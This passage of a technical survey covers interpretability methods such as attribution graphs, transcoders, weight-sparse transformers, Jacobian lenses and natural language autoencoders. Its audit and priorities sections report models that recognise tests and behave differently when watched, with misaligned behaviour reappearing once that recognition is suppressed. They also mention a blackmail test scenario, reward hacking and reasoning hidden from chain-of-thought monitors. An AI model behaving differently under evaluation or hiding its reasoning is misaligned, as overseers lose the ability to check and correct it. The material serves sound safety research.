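*Circuit Tracing* reports mixed results from a broader test. The influence of one feature on another in the graph correlated at 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. When the same change was made in the original model and the local replacement model, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8). The differences grew from layer to layer, so short paths through a graph are more trustworthy than long ones.

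### What the graph leaves unread

The transcoder's errors appear in the graph as error nodes. They feed into later features but have no inputs or labels, so a trace that reaches one has to stop there. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled letters. Nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't tell what had triggered the refusal.

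Without the error corrections, the replacement is much less accurate. For an 18-layer research model, the largest transcoder predicted the same next token as the original model 50% of the time. The test excluded tokens that the original model got wrong or predicted with at least 80% confidence, so the rate on ordinary text might be higher. The local replacement model's perfect match isn't evidence of accuracy, because the corrections guarantee it.

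*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that researchers should test how the whole replacement affects the model's predictions, because a transcoder can reproduce individual MLP outputs well and still change those predictions. On that test, transcoders did substantially worse than every version that kept a subset of the model's own neurons. Many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise", as the paper's subtitle puts it. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues had found that transcoders did much better than neurons, but they had simply set every neuron below a threshold to zero, which may have put neurons at a disadvantage.

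The graph also omits inactive features, even though a feature can matter because something has switched it off. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, and features for familiar people suppress them. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, a researcher needs to see that suppression. Ameisen and colleagues found the suppression by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

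Features can also be too specific. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Larger transcoders divided the concept even more finely. Because features are so specific, people have to group them by hand, and it is harder to tell whether two prompts use the same mechanism.

Finally, the graph doesn't explain attention. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". The graph shows an edge from the first "Sally" to the answer, but doesn't show why a head attended to that word. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in cases like this.

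### Why a head attends where it does

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, address this with a method called QK attribution. Before the softmax, a head's attention score is the product of the state at the query position, the matrix $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$, and the state at the key position. If an SAE has split both states into features, the score splits into pairs:

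$$\text{score} = \sum_{i,\,j} a_i\, b_j\; v_i^\top W_{QK}\, v_j \;+\; \text{terms for biases and SAE errors},$$

where $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the activations of features at the query and key positions, and $v_i$ and $v_j$ are their directions. With 100 active features at each position, there are 10,000 pairs for each head, so the researchers list them by size and read the largest.

They also need to know which heads carry a given edge. Two transcoder features may be many layers apart, with too many possible routes through heads to separate. Kamath and colleagues therefore use SAE features at every layer and draw edges only between neighboring layers. Several heads in one layer can still carry the same edge, but no edge passes through a chain of heads in different layers. The contribution of head $h$ is

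$$a_s\, a_t\, \big(v_t^\top W^h_O W^h_V\, v_s\big)\, A^h_{t,s} ,$$

where $A^h_{t,s}$ is the attention weight. The drawback is that SAEs don't replace the MLPs, so effects through MLPs are no longer linear and may hold only for that prompt.

For "Aunt Sally", the method filled in both missing steps. Some heads first carry "Aunt" to the following word, where the model forms a feature for the name of an aunt or uncle. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to the names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" features in the important heads' keys, the model predicted common aunt names instead of "Sally". This required changing 3 to 10% of all heads. Fewer than half as many were enough when the researchers froze the attention of the other heads, probably because those heads otherwise compensate.

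The method can also correct a plausible guess about how a model works. When asked whether a banana is yellow, the model answers "Yes". One set of heads attends from the color to "banana" when the two fit, and another set does so when they clash. Weakening the "yellow" feature and adding "red" at these heads changed the answer to "No". The researchers had expected the model to work out the banana's color and then compare it with "yellow", but they found no clear sign that it worked out the color first. The same heads seemed to check whether 18 + 5 = 23, again without clear evidence that the model had first computed the sum.

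A pair of features explains a head's score for one position, but attention also depends on the scores of all the other positions. Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find the pairs that kept a head from attending to other positions. Error nodes also remain a problem. On a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the method showed that heads attend to positions where a "correct answer" feature is active, such as 1945, but error nodes hid part of how the model identified 1945 as correct.

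### Replacing attention as well

A more ambitious approach is to replace attention layers with layers that are easier to interpret, as transcoders replace MLPs. An early update in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes an attempt to train a very wide attention layer to imitate an ordinary one. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) presents a version called Lorsa, which has far more heads than the original layer. Only a few heads are active at each token, and each writes along a single direction, so a Lorsa head behaves much like a feature.

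In 2026, the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University combined Lorsa with transcoders to build what they call complete replacement models. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announced a public tool that draws these graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, including one for the Dallas prompt. Attention heads now appear as separate nodes. For each head, Neuronpedia lists the pairs of features that made it attend from one position to another, so readers can see both what the head moved and why.

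Replacing more of the model also adds more error. Kamath and colleagues tried two ways of replacing or re-describing each attention layer's output, and the errors built up until error nodes dominated the graphs. The new tool makes attention easier to inspect, but it would take a separate test to show whether its graphs explain the original model better than earlier graphs did.

Another option is to change the model itself. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trained GPT-2 further so that its heads attend to far fewer positions. On average, the sparse version needed 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads to account for 90% of an edge between features. This simplifies the paths between features but doesn't explain why the remaining heads attend where they do.

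### Do cross-layer transcoders skip real steps?

Cross-layer features shorten traces by merging repeated steps, but they can also leave out steps that the model takes. For example, a "Dallas" feature could write both what the model adds for "Texas" in a middle layer and what it adds for "Austin" in a later one. The transcoder would then reproduce every MLP's output correctly without using a "Texas" feature.

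The training penalty favors this. For each active feature, it is

$$\lambda \tanh\!\big(c\, \lVert W_{\text{dec},i} \rVert\, a_i\big),$$

where $\lVert W_{\text{dec},i} \rVert$ is the length of all the feature's output vectors joined end to end. One feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers has a joint length of $\sqrt{4} = 2$. Four separate features that each write to one layer have lengths that add up to 4. Reusing an early feature is therefore cheaper than activating a new one later. In transcoders that just limit the number of active features, extra output vectors cost nothing.

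Researchers tested this on a two-layer network whose weights they set by hand. It takes four inputs, each 1 or −1, and computes whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ differs from $d$. The first layer has four neurons:

$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b - 1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b - a - 1), \quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c - d - 1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d - c - 1).$$

The second layer has one neuron, which computes the answer from the first layer's outputs as $i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1)$. If both pairs differ, two first-layer neurons output 1, so $i$ is 1. If only one pair differs, $i$ is 0.

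A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 inputs reproduced both layers perfectly without activating any second-layer features. Its first-layer features formed a lookup table. Four of them each responded to one input whose answer is true and wrote that answer directly into the second layer's output. Single-layer transcoders, which can't write to a later layer's output, kept the second step.

The same researchers found signs of this in real models. In GPT-2 small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while single-layer transcoders had about the same number at every layer. They also studied how Gemma 2 2B recites a standard software license in which "sell" ends a list of verbs. Single-layer transcoders revealed features for lists of present-tense verbs. Suppressing these features changed "sell" to "selling" in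 the real license and shifted predictions toward forms such as "publishing" and "printing" in an invented one. The researchers found no equivalent features in the cross-layer graph, so the recitation looked like pure memorization there.

Readers raised several objections online. One argued that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it makes wrong predictions on new inputs, and suggested testing the small network on inputs other than 1 and −1. One of the researchers agreed the test would be useful but replied that two different methods of multiplication can give the same answers on every input. Another reader thought the license example might just show one missing feature. A third had trained cross-layer transcoders on Qwen 3 with a separate penalty for each layer's output vector, which should remove the discount. The distribution of active features barely changed, so the shape of the penalty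 may not be the main cause.

The small network proves that a perfect reconstruction can hide a middle step, but it doesn't show how often this happens in language models. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge the risk. In their Copenhagen example, the single-layer graph shows Copenhagen and Denmark features activating each other in turn, which the cross-layer graph can't show.

For the Dallas prompt, the bias casts more doubt on the shortcut than on the middle step. "Texas" appeared in the graph even though the training tends to leave such steps out, and the swap to California supports its role. The direct edge from "Dallas" to "say Austin" could reflect a real association in the model, or the transcoder may have skipped a step between them. Likewise, a missing "spider" feature would be weak evidence that a model goes straight from "webs" and "legs" to "8".

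Graph scores can't settle this either. A common one, the replacement score, is the share of influence from the prompt to the answer that avoids error nodes. A shorter path has fewer chances to pass through an error node, so skipping a real step can raise the score. On one example prompt in *Circuit Tracing*, cross-layer transcoders scored 0.61 and single-layer ones 0.37. In *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), which gave both kinds the same limit of 360 active features per token, the best cross-layer version scored only 0.04 higher, averaged over 100 prompts.

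### A replication on a known circuit

Several groups have built their own versions of the method, as Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen describe. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested it on GPT-2 small's greater-than task, which earlier researchers had explained using neurons. The prompt was "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Goodfire's cross-layer transcoder had 589,824 features, with about 79 active at each token, and it predicted the same next token as GPT-2 59% of the time.

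The graph led to relevant features without any experiments designed for the task. The feature with the largest effect on the answer "18" was in layer 8. In ordinary text, it is active just before the larger years in a list of dates, including one written in Roman numerals. Another feature promotes even numbers after odd ones and is also active just before an opposite, as in "pros and cons".

But these features explain the comparison less clearly than the neurons did. The neurons raise later years and lower earlier ones, and the cutoff moves with the year in the prompt. The layer-8 feature mainly promotes years above 60 whatever the starting year, so it would promote 62 even when the starting year is 90. Another feature affects the answer only when the starting year is 11, which looks more like a memorized case than a general comparison. The 14th most influential of 137 features works against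 the task by promoting small numbers.

The mechanism found with the transcoder may be real despite these differences. Goodfire selected the features using one prompt, so features specific to 1711 were likely to appear. The analysis also measured only each feature's direct contribution to the logits, summed over all the layers it writes to. Several narrow features could together produce a general comparison. One could test this by changing the features in GPT-2 and checking whether the preferred years shift as the combination predicts.

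### Models with sparse weights

A model trained to be readable from the start doesn't need a replacement. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small transformers of this kind to write Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron can read from and write to only a few entries of the residual stream. This discourages the model from spreading a concept over many entries.

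For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they fixed every other part of the model at its average value. The circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models with the same prediction error. Removing only a task's circuit severely damaged performance on that task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

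One circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. It has 12 nodes and 9 edges:

1. The first MLP writes two signals at the opening mark. One is positive for any quotation mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A head in layer 10 uses the first signal as its key, so the last token attends to the opening mark.
3. The head copies the second signal to the last token, where it raises the logit of the matching mark.

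This is a complete trace of an intermediate state from its formation to the output, including why the head attends where it does. It needs no error nodes or frozen attention, because every edge is one of the model's own weights. The main parts of the circuit have a total of 41 connections to the rest of the model, few enough for a person to check what else those parts do.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes one bracket or two at the end of a Python list. An attention head estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all preceding text. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute this average and make the model omit the second bracket. The full model made this mistake, as did ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting an unexpected error is much stronger evidence for an explanation than only reproducing correct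 answers.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether single weights make sense outside such hand-picked tasks. They set a weight to zero, found where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. A rule passed if, on new text, restoring the weight only where the rule applied repaired at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else repaired at most 25%. By their strictest count, 15% of the nonzero weights in Gao and colleagues' model had such a rule, compared with 0.4% in the ordinary model Pythia-70m. In a fairer comparison between two models with the same design and training text, the rates were 9.6% for the sparse model and 1.5% for the ordinary one. Most nonzero weights in the sparse models therefore still lack a simple description.

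Gao and colleagues also have early results on using sparse models to explain existing ones. They train a sparse model together with "bridges", maps that translate its states into an ordinary model's states and back. They also run hybrids, which begin in one model and continue in the other, and train the sparse model to keep the hybrids' predictions close to the ordinary model's. This checks intermediate states as well as the final output, but the sparse model is still a substitute that could reach the same states in a different way.

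The main obstacle is the compute and researcher time required. Gao and colleagues describe their models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and they don't expect such models to match the leading ones. After an algorithm had isolated each of the three circuits they studied, a researcher still needed about a day to explain it by hand. At a given size, making the weights sparser also makes the model less capable. Larger sparse models improve this trade-off, but Barez and colleagues report that it remains difficult to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, fewer than the roughly 124 million in GPT-2 small.

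## Can an unreadable state be translated into words?

Researchers must label neurons and transcoder features before they can read a trace through them. They have also tried to translate the state directly, into either a ranked list of words from the model's vocabulary or sentences written by another model. If a translation of the state at "webs" included "spider", a researcher would know which experiments were worth running, such as patching in a state from a prompt about scorpions or asking the model for the animal's class.

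### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The oldest of these methods is the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist described in 2020. It skips the remaining layers and applies the final normalization and the unembedding matrix directly to an intermediate state. It works poorly in early layers, where a state may not correspond to any word.

The tuned lens followed in 2023. It first passes the state through a learned linear map, with a separate map for each layer, trained so that the resulting prediction matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. This corrects for changes in direction between layers, but it also trains the map to predict the final output from whatever usually leads to it. A state that combines "spider" with "number of legs" usually leads to "8", so the map can produce "8" before the model has computed it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace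 in Language Models*, the July 2026 study behind the spider and Spanish experiments, reports that the tuned lens tends to do this and that it was less useful than the plain logit lens for revealing unspoken intermediate steps.

### The Jacobian lens

The same study introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which measures how a state affects what the model later says. Suppose someone nudges the state at layer $\ell$ and token $t$ very slightly. The final-layer states at that token and all later ones then shift in proportion to the nudge, and the matrix of these proportions is called the Jacobian. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over pairs of positions and over a thousand prompts that resembled the model's training text:

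$$J_\ell = \underset{p,\; t \le s}{\text{mean}}\;\; \frac{\partial h^{(p)}_{L,s}}{\partial h^{(p)}_{\ell,t}} .$$

Here $p$ is the prompt, $s$ is the position of the affected state and $L$ is the last layer. This gives one fixed matrix $J_\ell$ per layer. To read a state $h$, one multiplies it by $J_\ell$, then applies the model's usual normalization $N$ and unembedding $W_U$ to get the token scores $W_U\,N(J_\ell h)$. The highest-scoring tokens are those the state would, on average, make the model more likely to output, immediately or later. Replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

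The averaging separates what a state generally disposes the model to say from what one prompt happens to use it for. Suppose that adding one unit of a "spider" direction changes the later logits as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Prompt | "spider" | "8" | "arachnid" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0 |
| The class of the animal that spins webs is | 0.5 | 0 | 2.0 |
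| The animal that spins webs is called a | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| She looked up at the web and saw a | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The direction would translate as "8" if we used only the Jacobian from the first prompt. Using the average Jacobian, it translates as "spider", because its effect on "spider" recurs across prompts while its other effects depend on the question.

Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence about an old painting while silently working out 3² − 2. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens gave "arithmetic" and "math" at earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven", though neither number appeared in the model's output. In the last few layers, it gave "edly", the rest of the word.

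### Testing a readout with a swap

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model uses what the lens shows by changing the state and seeing how the answer changed. In one experiment, they asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. At the colon before the answer, "Soccer" appeared strongly in the lens, and the model answered "Soccer". When they swapped the soccer and rugby parts of the state at every token position, the model answered "Rugby".

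The exchange uses the two tokens' lens vectors, which are rows of $W_U J_\ell$. Let $V$ be the matrix with these vectors as its columns and $V^\dagger$ its pseudoinverse, which calculates how much of each one the state contains. Then

$$c = V^\dagger h, \qquad h_{\text{patched}} = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big),$$

where $\sigma$ swaps the two numbers in $c$. For example, let the soccer vector be (1, 0, 0), the rugby vector (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the state (3.6, 0.8, 5). This state contains 3 units of soccer and 1 of rugby. After the swap it contains 1 and 3, which makes it (2.8, 2.4, 5). The third entry, which belongs to neither sport, stays the same. A simple dot product with the rugby vector would have given 2.8 instead of 1, because the two vectors overlap and most of that 2.8 comes from soccer.

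The researchers repeated this across fourteen categories, choosing new items that were not among the model's ten most likely answers. The swap moved the new item into the top five in 88% of trials.

The "Rugby" vector is by construction a direction that tends to make the model say "Rugby", so that figure is weaker evidence than it looks. A different experiment avoids this problem. The researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations and asked what it noticed. When they added the "lightning" vector to the states at the user's message, the model said "lightning" when naming the thought but not earlier in its reply. The vector therefore did more than push the model toward one word everywhere. The earlier swap from "spider" to "ant" is also stronger evidence than the sports swap, because the model then answered "6" rather than "ant".

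### How much of a state the lens covers

Gurnee and colleagues define J-space as the set of states one can build by adding a few lens vectors with positive weights. They usually allow at most 25 vectors, about as many as they found meaningfully active at once. They need a limit because there are more tokens than dimensions, so combining unlimited lens vectors could reproduce almost any state. The J-space part of a state accounted for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activations at every layer.

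To find out what that small part does, the researchers recorded the model's state just before it responded to "Tell me about" some concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They split each resulting vector into two parts, a combination of 16 lens vectors and a remainder. The lens part held only 6 to 7% of the variance, but in the swap experiment it moved the new item into the top five in 59% of trials. The remainder, scaled to the same strength, did so in 5%, and its effect fell to zero when the researchers also prevented later layers from writing the concept back into the J-space.

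When a question asks the model to name something, a small part of the state accounts for nearly all of the effect. This doesn't hold for everything the model does. In the Spanish experiment, for example, the model still continued the passage in Spanish after the swap.

A missing word is also weak evidence that a state lacks the information. Gurnee and colleagues showed the model a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When they asked for the next word, the model supplied an adjective, but "adjective" was not among the top ten lens words at any position in the passage. When they asked which part of speech would come next, "adjective" was in the top ten at three positions. The model used the property in both cases, but it seems to have put the label into a readable form only when the question required it.

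The lens has other limits that matter for tracing:

- It can only name concepts that match a single token. If a model splits numbers into digits, no lens vector stands for "twenty-two". Gurnee and colleagues describe extensions for longer phrases.
- In roughly the first third of the layers, the readouts are mostly noise.
- It measures the effect of very small changes so, like attribution patching, it can miss neurons that only a larger change would switch on. Effects with opposite signs on different prompts can also cancel in the average.
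- It treats all the layers after the state as one matrix, so it gives no information about which heads and MLPs carried the effect.

A lens can label a node in a circuit but can't identify the edges between nodes. Someone who reads "spider" at layer 15 and "eight" at layer 25 still needs path patching or an attribution graph to find out how the model got from one to the other.

### An outside review

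Anthropic asked an outside researcher to assess the study. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* accepts the study's main scientific claim, that the model stores intermediate results in a kind of shared working memory. The reviewer found the arithmetic results especially persuasive because the steps of a calculation became readable in separate bands of layers, in the expected order.

The review considers another explanation for the effect of swaps in two-step questions such as "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is". France and Paris might share a general "Frenchness" direction. The model could then add Frenchness to "capital city" and get Paris, without representing France as a separate step. The depth test described earlier for the spider prompt also counts against this explanation, because swapping the middle step in Claude took effect at earlier layers than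 swapping the answer.

The reviewer's replication on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B was less clear. Swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the middle step. The reviewer suspects that the questions were too easy and included too many closely related pairs, like France and Paris. That is plausible, but until someone repeats the test with harder questions, swaps are much better evidence for a separate middle step in Claude than in Qwen. The tests on multilingual prompts and typing errors replicated, and asking the model to name what it was thinking of had a weak effect in the right direction. The tests on poetry and arithmetic failed, perhaps because of mistakes in the replication or because Qwen is a weaker model.

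The reviewer expects the lens to be more useful for generating hypotheses about a model's behavior than for confirming them, and predicts many false positives. The reviewer also warns that lenses may work less well on models trained to reason in vectors, whose states could drift away from the directions that match words. Making a lens takes relatively little data and computation. In the original study's tests, ten prompts worked almost as well as a thousand, and the reviewer needed about an hour on eight high-end chips to make a rough lens for a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters.

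The reviewer, working with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, also found a new pattern in Qwen, whose vocabulary includes Chinese tokens that each express a whole phrase. On ambiguous text, the lens often produced tokens meaning "what does this mean" or "this sentence". For example, these tokens appeared after a line that could be prose or verse, and words such as "song" or "poem" followed in later layers. The model seems to have detected the ambiguity and begun to resolve it.

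The interventions only partly support this. Pushing the states away from these directions made the model more likely to miss a pun or stop rhyming. But removing the directions or pushing at any single position had little effect. The tokens might therefore be a sign of confusion and not part of the process that resolves it. A readout that seems to name a strategy needs the same causal tests as any other label.

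### Why averaging slopes works

The August 2026 paper *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* asks what the average Jacobian represents mathematically. For a state with a single entry $h$, let $f(h)$ be the final state it leads to and $p(h)$ the probability density of $h$. Integrating by parts gives

$$\mathbb{E}[f'(h)] = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(h)\,(\log p)'(h)\big].$$

If $h$ follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, then $(\log p)'(h) = -(h-\mu)/\sigma^2$, and the right-hand side becomes

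$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[f(h)\,(h-\mu)\big]}{\sigma^2},$$

which is the slope of the best straight-line fit to $f$. The same holds for vectors. If the states were normally distributed, the J-lens would therefore be the best possible linear prediction of the model's average later states.

For other distributions, the average slope and the best-fit slope differ. With $f(h) = h^3$, both are 3 if $h$ is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. If $h$ is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the average slope is 1 and the best-fit slope is 0.6. In Qwen3-8B, both this gap and the smallest error a linear map can achieve were larger in layers further from the output. The paper gives this as the reason the lens fails in early layers.

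The outside review takes nearly the opposite view of the gap, arguing that the J-lens beats the tuned lens because it uses a slope instead of a best fit. A best fit picks up whatever usually accompanies "basketball", including conclusions the model has not yet computed, whereas a slope shows only what a little more "basketball" would change. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the theorem treats the final state as a function of one intermediate state alone. In a transformer, the final state also depends on the states at other tokens, which are correlated with the one under study. A best fit would absorb their influence, while a slope would not. The lenses also have different targets. According to the review, a J-lens restricted to the next token scored only slightly better than the logit lens, so much of its measured advantage comes from including later tokens.

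*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* also found that a small share of position pairs dominates the average. Some pairs link a token to itself or its near neighbors, and others involve a few positions that influence many later tokens or gather information from many earlier ones. Building the lens from only the 10 to 20% of positions with the strongest effects made it significantly better at finding the right intermediate concepts.

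In October, Anthropic announced the J++ lens, an improvement on the J-lens based on a similar idea. It groups similar states, computes a Jacobian for each group and learns a weight for each, which mostly means discarding the groups that produce poor readouts. It found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the J-lens did. It is still one linear map per layer, so it has the same basic limits.

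### Natural language autoencoders

A ranked list of words can't express a sentence such as "the user is probably a Russian speaker writing in English". Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method that can. A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, consists of two language models, both made from copies of the model under study:

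- The verbalizer receives a state in place of one token's embedding and writes a description of it.
- The reconstructor reads only that description and tries to recover the original vector.

If $z$ is the description and $R$ the reconstructor, training minimizes the average of $\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2$. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor always outputs the average state and 1 if it recovers every state exactly.

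Starting from plain copies failed because the verbalizer had never received a middle-layer state as input and wrote nonsense. The researchers therefore first trained both models on summaries. They cut passages off at random points, recorded the state at the last token, and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarize the text up to there. The verbalizer learned to produce the summary from the state, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. With this training alone, the two models explained 30 to 40% of the variance.

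Reinforcement learning then improved the descriptions. The verbalizer wrote several for each state, and training favored those from which the reconstructor came closest to the original state. At the same time, the reconstructor trained on the new descriptions. The final NLAs explained 60 to 80% of the variance in the states.

This objective doesn't require the descriptions to mean what they appear to mean. The two models could have developed a private code in which, say, the order of paragraphs carries information. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the descriptions' ordinary meaning.

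The researchers also tested whether a description captures something the model uses. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ends with "grab it", and the NLA's description of the state at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese" throughout the description. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two resulting vectors to the model's state. When they scaled this difference up enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often chose "mouse" or "house", though the steering succeeded only about half the time.

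This edit could have worked just by making the model more likely to say "mouse". A second experiment avoided that problem. The model was supposed to give an odd number, but its instructions included the information that even numbers would earn a reward, and it almost always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's descriptions and steered with the resulting vector at a single token. This made odd answers more common than steering with a random vector did, even though the edit contained no number for the model to repeat.

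### What audits found, and what the explanations got wrong

Anthropic used NLAs to examine Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the NLA's descriptions referred to a Russian-speaking user well before the model wrote any Russian. The same pattern appeared in transcripts that switched to four other languages. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. They then found such examples in the training data, which is good evidence of this cause because it doesn't depend on the NLA.

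In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose correct answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had already worked out 491 and relied on that answer. Circuit analysis supported this hypothesis. An attribution graph traced the final answer to both numbers, with a stronger contribution from the precomputed 491.

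The researchers also looked for signs that the model suspected a test without saying so. In one scenario, the model had the chance to blackmail an engineer. It declined and wrote nothing about a test, but one description of its state read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Nobody can observe the model's belief directly, so the researchers checked whether the frequency of such descriptions changed as expected. They were more common in evaluations than in ordinary use, and they became less common when the researchers made the scenarios more realistic. The method flagged two of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, both of them conversations about designing evaluations.

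The descriptions nevertheless contain many false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the claims about the input text, which can be verified. For a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims about a text's general theme were more often true than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several neighboring tokens were more reliable than isolated ones. Deleting a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy for checking individual claims. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even as the reconstructions improved.

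It isn't clear how far these rules of thumb apply to claims about the model's reasoning, which are the claims that matter for tracing and can't be checked against the text. There is some reason for caution because the verbalizer, a capable language model, was first trained to summarize text and may fill gaps with plausible details. For example, "the model plans to say 8" could be a reasonable guess based on a state that represents only the question.

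The three NLAs for Claude models each read a single layer, about two thirds of the way through the model. A researcher can compare descriptions across tokens, but following a state through the layers would require a separate NLA for each layer. The J-lens covers every layer and takes much less compute to make. According to the outside review, auditing agents did about as well with the J-lens as with NLAs in some settings, but were much worse with the J-lens at explaining language switching and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored).

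### The laboratories' change of priorities

Translating a state is a more modest goal than explaining all the computation that produced it, and two leading interpretability teams have moved toward goals of this kind. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that their team at Google DeepMind had stopped focusing on completely reverse-engineering neural networks. The team would instead choose problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe, and measure progress on concrete tasks.

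Their main example came from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behavior. The rate of misaligned behavior fell to 0%, partly because the model had become better at recognizing tests. When researchers subtracted a single steering vector for that recognition, without tracing a circuit, misaligned behavior reappeared at a rate of about 8%.

The DeepMind team's experience with sparse autoencoders also influenced the decision. The team had spent much of 2024 improving how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed activations, but later concluded that it had learned little from this about whether they were useful. Results on practical tasks were often disappointing. For example, the team had expected classifiers built on a few readable features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't.

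Nanda, Engels and colleagues don't argue that everyone should stop trying to reverse-engineer models, and they accept that it might work with more time and investment. Some readers objected to their reasoning. One argued that major scientific advances seldom come from people who can say beforehand what their work will be good for, and that a field that plans only for the near future may never understand intelligence well enough to make it safe. Another replied that most progress comes from incremental work.

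A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team's main aim had been to break models into interpretable parts and describe how those parts interact. It now favors research that can help with safety immediately or within about 18 months, partly because fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text is turning out to be tractable.

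Researchers can also now learn less from what models write. Many safety checks rely on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic already uses translation tools to monitor deployed models, but its team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

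## What has tracing found in models that reason in vectors?

Latent reasoning models pass a vector from each reasoning step to the next, without first turning their final state into a word as a model that reasons in writing must. They often write nothing until the answer, so researchers have to trace the reasoning through the vectors. Most of the tracing so far has used two designs, Coconut and CODI.

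### How the models produce latent thoughts

When an ordinary model reasons in writing, it uses its final-layer state to choose a token, and that token's embedding becomes its next input. Only this token carries information from the last layer back to the first. Attention can't, because a head in layer 5, for example, reads other positions' states from before layer 5. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so each one can carry at most about 16 bits.

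Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, removed this restriction. Their method, Coconut, feeds the final state straight back into the model:

$$h_t = F(x, e_1, \ldots, e_t), \qquad e_{t+1} = g(h_t).$$

Here $x$ is the question, $F$ is the transformer, $h_t$ is its final-layer state at the latest position, and $e_{t+1}$ is the next input. In Coconut, $g$ leaves the vector unchanged. One marker token comes before the latent thoughts and another comes after them. The number of latent thoughts is fixed, often at six. The model then answers in words.

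Coconut models first learn from written solutions. The researchers then replace the first written step with one or more latent thoughts, then the first two steps, and so on until no written steps remain. They score the model only on the remaining words. Hao and colleagues point out that this trains a thought to help predict what comes next, not to compress the step it replaced.

Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, use a single model as both teacher and student. As the teacher, it writes out its reasoning and then answers. As the student, it produces six latent thoughts and then answers. Training minimizes

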